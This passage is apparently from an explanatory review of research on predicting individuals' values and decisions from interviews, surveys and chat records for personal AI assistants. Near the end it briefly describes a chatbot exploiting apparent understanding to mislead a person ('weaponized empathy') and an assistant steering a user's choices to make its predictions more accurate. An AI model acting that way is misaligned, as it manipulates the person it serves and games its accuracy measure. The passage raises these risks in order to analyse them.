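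With only demographic facts about a person, Opus 5.5 mostly made generic predictions. Of these, 75% matched the predictions of a model that knew nothing about the person, and 61% matched the person's decisions. With the combined record, its predictions were more individual and more accurate: 64% matched the uninformed model's predictions, and 73% matched the person's decisions.

Most of these figures concern answers from the same round as the interview. When Park and colleagues scored the predictions against answers people gave two weeks later, accuracy fell to 68.5% for predictions based on the interview and 67.7% for those based on survey answers, and hardly changed for those based on demographic facts. Accuracy fell most for predictions based on survey answers, perhaps because answers from one sitting share a mood or a way of reading the questions. Three of the researchers founded a company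 that develops such simulations after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### What the model finds in a transcript

To see where the accuracy came from, the researchers had Opus 5.5 check 200 transcripts for the answer to each survey question. On average, participants stated the answer to about one question in ten, and stated or implied the answer to about four in ten. One participant mentioned being on disability for 17 years, which means she has no supervisor at work. Another said he votes in nearly every election, so he probably voted in 2016.

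Attitudes were harder to infer. In their transcripts, people stated or implied the answer to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes, and they stated the answer outright for just 1% of the attitude questions. The model often had to rely on a person's general politics, for example by inferring a view on the death penalty from "I am very liberal or progressive".

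That kind of inference works less well for people with an unusual mix of views. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in predictions from demographic facts, and 0.38 in predictions from the combined record. So even with the combined record, the model makes people more consistently left-wing or right-wing than they are. For example, an assistant might wrongly assume that a conservative user doesn't want strict privacy laws.

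The weak coverage of moral attitudes reflects the script more than interviews in general, since the script devoted far more time to household bills than to moral questions. A person's own answers to related questions predicted their attitudes better than the interview did, so other people's survey answers weren't needed to fill the gap. The interview was the better predictor for work, religion, class and well-being. A developer who wants to know someone's views on privacy should therefore ask about privacy, and can then use a conversation to learn the circumstances in which those views will matter.

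The interview could also have been much shorter. Survey accuracy was still 67.1% with a random 80% of the transcript removed, compared with 69.4% for the full transcript. A bullet-point summary of the full transcript reached 68.7%, keeping more than nine-tenths of the interview's advantage over demographic facts in a form that a person could read and correct.

### Why the games come out differently

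The games were the only part of the study in which participants' choices affected their income, and no record predicted those choices better than demographic facts did. The stakes were small. Participants had $5 to divide in the dictator game, and each player received between $2 and $8 in the prisoner's dilemma.

All five records did worse than a smaller model that the researchers trained on other participants' choices. That model gave nearly everyone the same answer and had an error of 0.24. It could do better than predicting the average for everyone because another single guess can have a lower error on this measure. Suppose 70% of people cooperate, which counts as 1, and the rest defect, which counts as 0. Predicting 0.7 for everyone gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting cooperation for everyone gives 0.30.

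One reason for the failure is that the transcripts contained almost nothing relevant. Nobody said how they would play, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. People talked about their childhoods and debts, which reveal little about how they would split $5 with a stranger.

Opus 5.5 also predicted that people would choose whatever earned them the most money, and the richer records didn't reduce this bias. After training on other people's choices, the model instead predicted too much generosity. People's own play also varied from one round to the next.

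Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is involved. They propose adding questions like those on the social value orientation slider. This would test whether talking to people is a poor way to predict such behavior or whether the interviews covered the wrong subject. The study's results fit both explanations, because no participant discussed sharing money with strangers and then did it.

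The AI-moderated interviews with homeowners and the games in the London laboratory were also of little use in predicting a different kind of decision. Records seem to best predict decisions that resemble what was recorded.

### Do choices in one task predict choices in another?

People's choices in other tasks might predict their play better than what they say does. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Centaur* with 601 people and 12 tasks in four categories. Bandit tasks involve learning which options pay best, tradeoff tasks concern risk and delay, and structure tasks involve sorting figures or estimating quantities. The social tasks were a public-goods game, an ultimatum game and the social value orientation slider. Each participant completed all three tasks in two of the categories.

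The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on human choices from many earlier experiments. They then trained it to predict a person's choices in one task from a transcript of the same person's choices in another. They tested it on about 120 people whose choices were not used in training.

The researchers also gave the model a stranger's transcript from the same task, because a good score might only mean it had learned how people in general behave. The table shows how much more probability the model gave to a person's actual choices when it had that person's own transcript rather than a stranger's. The percentages are calculated from the paper's scores.

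| Choices to predict | Transcript from the same task | From another task in the same category | From a different category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 4% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Tradeoff | 14% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Structure | 1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Social | 13% | 4% | 0.5% |

A gain of 4% means that the model gives a choice a probability of 52% instead of 50%. So a person's earlier gambles help somewhat in predicting her other gambles, and her play in one social game helps slightly in predicting her play in another. Her gambles barely help in predicting how she treats other people.

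Asano and colleagues conclude that their model carries individual tendencies across both related and unrelated tasks. But their main comparison averages the three columns of figures, which hides how little the last column contributes. A check of the model's internal state also gives little support for their conclusion. From a person's choices in other categories, researchers could tell whether that person scored above or below the median on a social measure only 55% of the time, slightly less often than with the untrained model.

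The test may understate how much a transcript helps at the start of a new task. The model predicts a person's choices in order, using their earlier choices in the same task. By the tenth round of a game, it has nine rounds of direct evidence, so a transcript from another task adds little. An assistant has no such evidence when it gets a new kind of request, and the gain from a transcript might be larger if measured only on first choices.

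The social games also had unusual stakes. The researchers picked one of nine tasks at random and paid a £3 bonus to the 50 people who scored best in it. A player who gave away half her points therefore gave up only some chance of the bonus, and the slider had no payoff. These choices are weaker evidence of what people will sacrifice than the term "economic game" suggests.

Jackson and colleagues had already used type vectors to show that a few traits can describe a person's play across several games. The new results fit that finding but suggest it has a limit. A developer who wants to tune the woman's mail assistant can't expect to learn much from her attitude to lotteries, and would do better to collect a few of her decisions about messages.

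### Recognising oneself in the record

Instead of testing predictions, developers could ask people whether the record of their values is right. *AI and My Values* took this approach with 20 people in their twenties, recruited through the researchers' own networks. Over about a month, each person sent around 160 messages to Day, a chatbot told to chat like a friend but given no instruction to ask about values. A language model then extracted the person's values from the conversations.

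Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that a map of topics from their chats was accurate, and 13 were convinced by the end of the study that AI can understand human values.

The same system did less well when it filled in a 57-item values questionnaire on each person's behalf. It matched the person's own answer exactly on 30% of items and came within one point, on a scale from 1 to 6, on 64%. If both had answered at random, the figures would have been about 17% and 44%. When participants saw unlabeled charts of their own answers and the system's, 15 of the 20 chose their own as the better portrait.

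In the blind test of AI personas, participants wrote questions and rated each persona's answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6. The persona based on their chats averaged 4.8, the one based on their questionnaire 4.6 and the opposite persona 2.3. The random persona averaged 3.7, above the scale's midpoint of 3.5. So participants recognised something of themselves in the chat-based answers, but any agreeable reply could have got much of the same score. One participant gave a 6 to both his own persona and its opposite, explaining that the two answers didn't contradict each other.

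People can also recognise themselves in a model's answer because of the explanation that comes with it. One participant, P6, had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model gave him 2 because he had never mentioned the subject to Day. He decided that the model was right after reading its reasoning that this was "not really something I think about". He may have gained an insight, but the model had only inferred indifference from his silence, and its fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer.

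Questionnaire answers can also misrepresent a person's values. One participant preferred the model's chart and realised that she had misread several questions. Another said that Korean respondents tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that he or she might answer more decisively next time. So when a person's answers differ from the model's, her later agreement with the model can't show which were right. Her decisions would be better evidence, but the study didn't collect data on them.

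### Input, reward model or weights

A model still needs a way to use a record that predicts well. The 1,000-person study allows a fairly clean comparison of two ways, because the researchers used the same open model, Qwen3.5-27B, with and without training to use people's records. The training examples were other participants' answers to the survey.

| Model | Information about the person | Training on other participants | Survey accuracy |
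|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Interview and survey answers | No | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Interview and survey answers | Yes | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Demographic facts | Yes | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview and survey answers | No | 72.8% |
| Decision trees (a standard statistical method) | Demographic facts and survey answers | Yes | 72.6% |

Training added six points, but only when the model also had a detailed record in its input. Training and supplying a record therefore complement each other. Nobody trained a separate model for each participant, and each person's information stayed in the input throughout, as in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

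The trained model had the advantage of having seen hundreds of other people answer the test questions. An assistant often lacks such data, and has none for the letter that arrives in the woman's inbox tomorrow. The advantage shrank in *Cross-Centaur* when Asano and colleagues left a task out of the training entirely. Their model then improved only slightly on the version trained on earlier experiments, and did worse in three of the 12 tasks, including the social value orientation slider.

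If the woman corrects a record in the input, the change takes effect with the next message. The drawback is that the model has to process thousands of words for every decision. Summaries shorten the input. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) proposes short written descriptions of a person's values, and reports that they keep more than 70% of the predictive information in the examples they summarise. *ValueSim* (2025) instead expands facts about a person into a life story. A story may give a model more context, but the person would have to check it for details that aren't true of her.

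A personal reward model's mistakes are especially harmful because the assistant searches for replies that score well. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 replies to the woman's manager, and she would accept 10 of them. A reward model that classifies 90% of replies correctly would label 9 of those 10 acceptable, but also 9 of the 90 she would reject. If the assistant picks one of these 18 at random, it has an even chance of picking one she would reject.

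There is little evidence on how personal reward models compare with the other approaches. Blair and colleagues built one from reflective dialogue, but it had mixed results compared with small neural networks, and they didn't train an agent with it. Until somebody does, the sensible default for a personal assistant is to put a readable record of the person's values in a capable model's input, and to train the model to read such records in general.

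### Predicting someone and acting well for her

An accurate prediction can be useful to anyone who has it. An insurer with a good model of the woman would know the smallest discount she would accept in exchange for her step count. Her own assistant could use the same model to refuse on her behalf until the offer improved. The model's held-out accuracy would be the same in both cases. *AI and My Values* warns of a related danger, "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of a person to mislead her.

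Even a loyal assistant shouldn't copy every choice it correctly predicts a person will make, such as selling a colleague's number or lying about the dentist.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that she would let her pharmacist see a letter from the hospital, and that a wrong disclosure would be ten times as bad for her as being asked. The expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 if it sends the letter and 1 if it asks, so it should ask. It should send the letter without asking only if it is more than 90% sure. An assistant that is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong could therefore serve her better than one that predicts slightly more of her decisions but is equally confident about all of them.

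An assistant can also improve its accuracy by making a person easier to predict. If it predicts that she will share something and always lists that option first, she will choose it more often when she is busy, which makes the forecast more accurate. A developer who rewarded accuracy alone would also reward this steering.

Park and colleagues and Asano and colleagues measured prediction, and *AI and My Values* measured perceived likeness. None of them tested whether having the record made a model serve anybody better. Among the earlier experiments, Liang and colleagues' online shop came closest. They measured whether buyers were better off, but only by requirements the researchers had assigned. Hyk and Saisubramanian's test with 30 people covered only drinks, snacks and similar choices.

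A direct test would need an assistant that does real work for people over several months. A random half would get an assistant with their value record, and the rest would get the same model without it. Researchers would count the actions that people reversed, complained about or regretted, and the questions that interrupted them unnecessarily. They would also ask the people who received the assistant's messages whether it had treated them honestly, since a user's satisfaction wouldn't reveal a lie that her manager never discovered.
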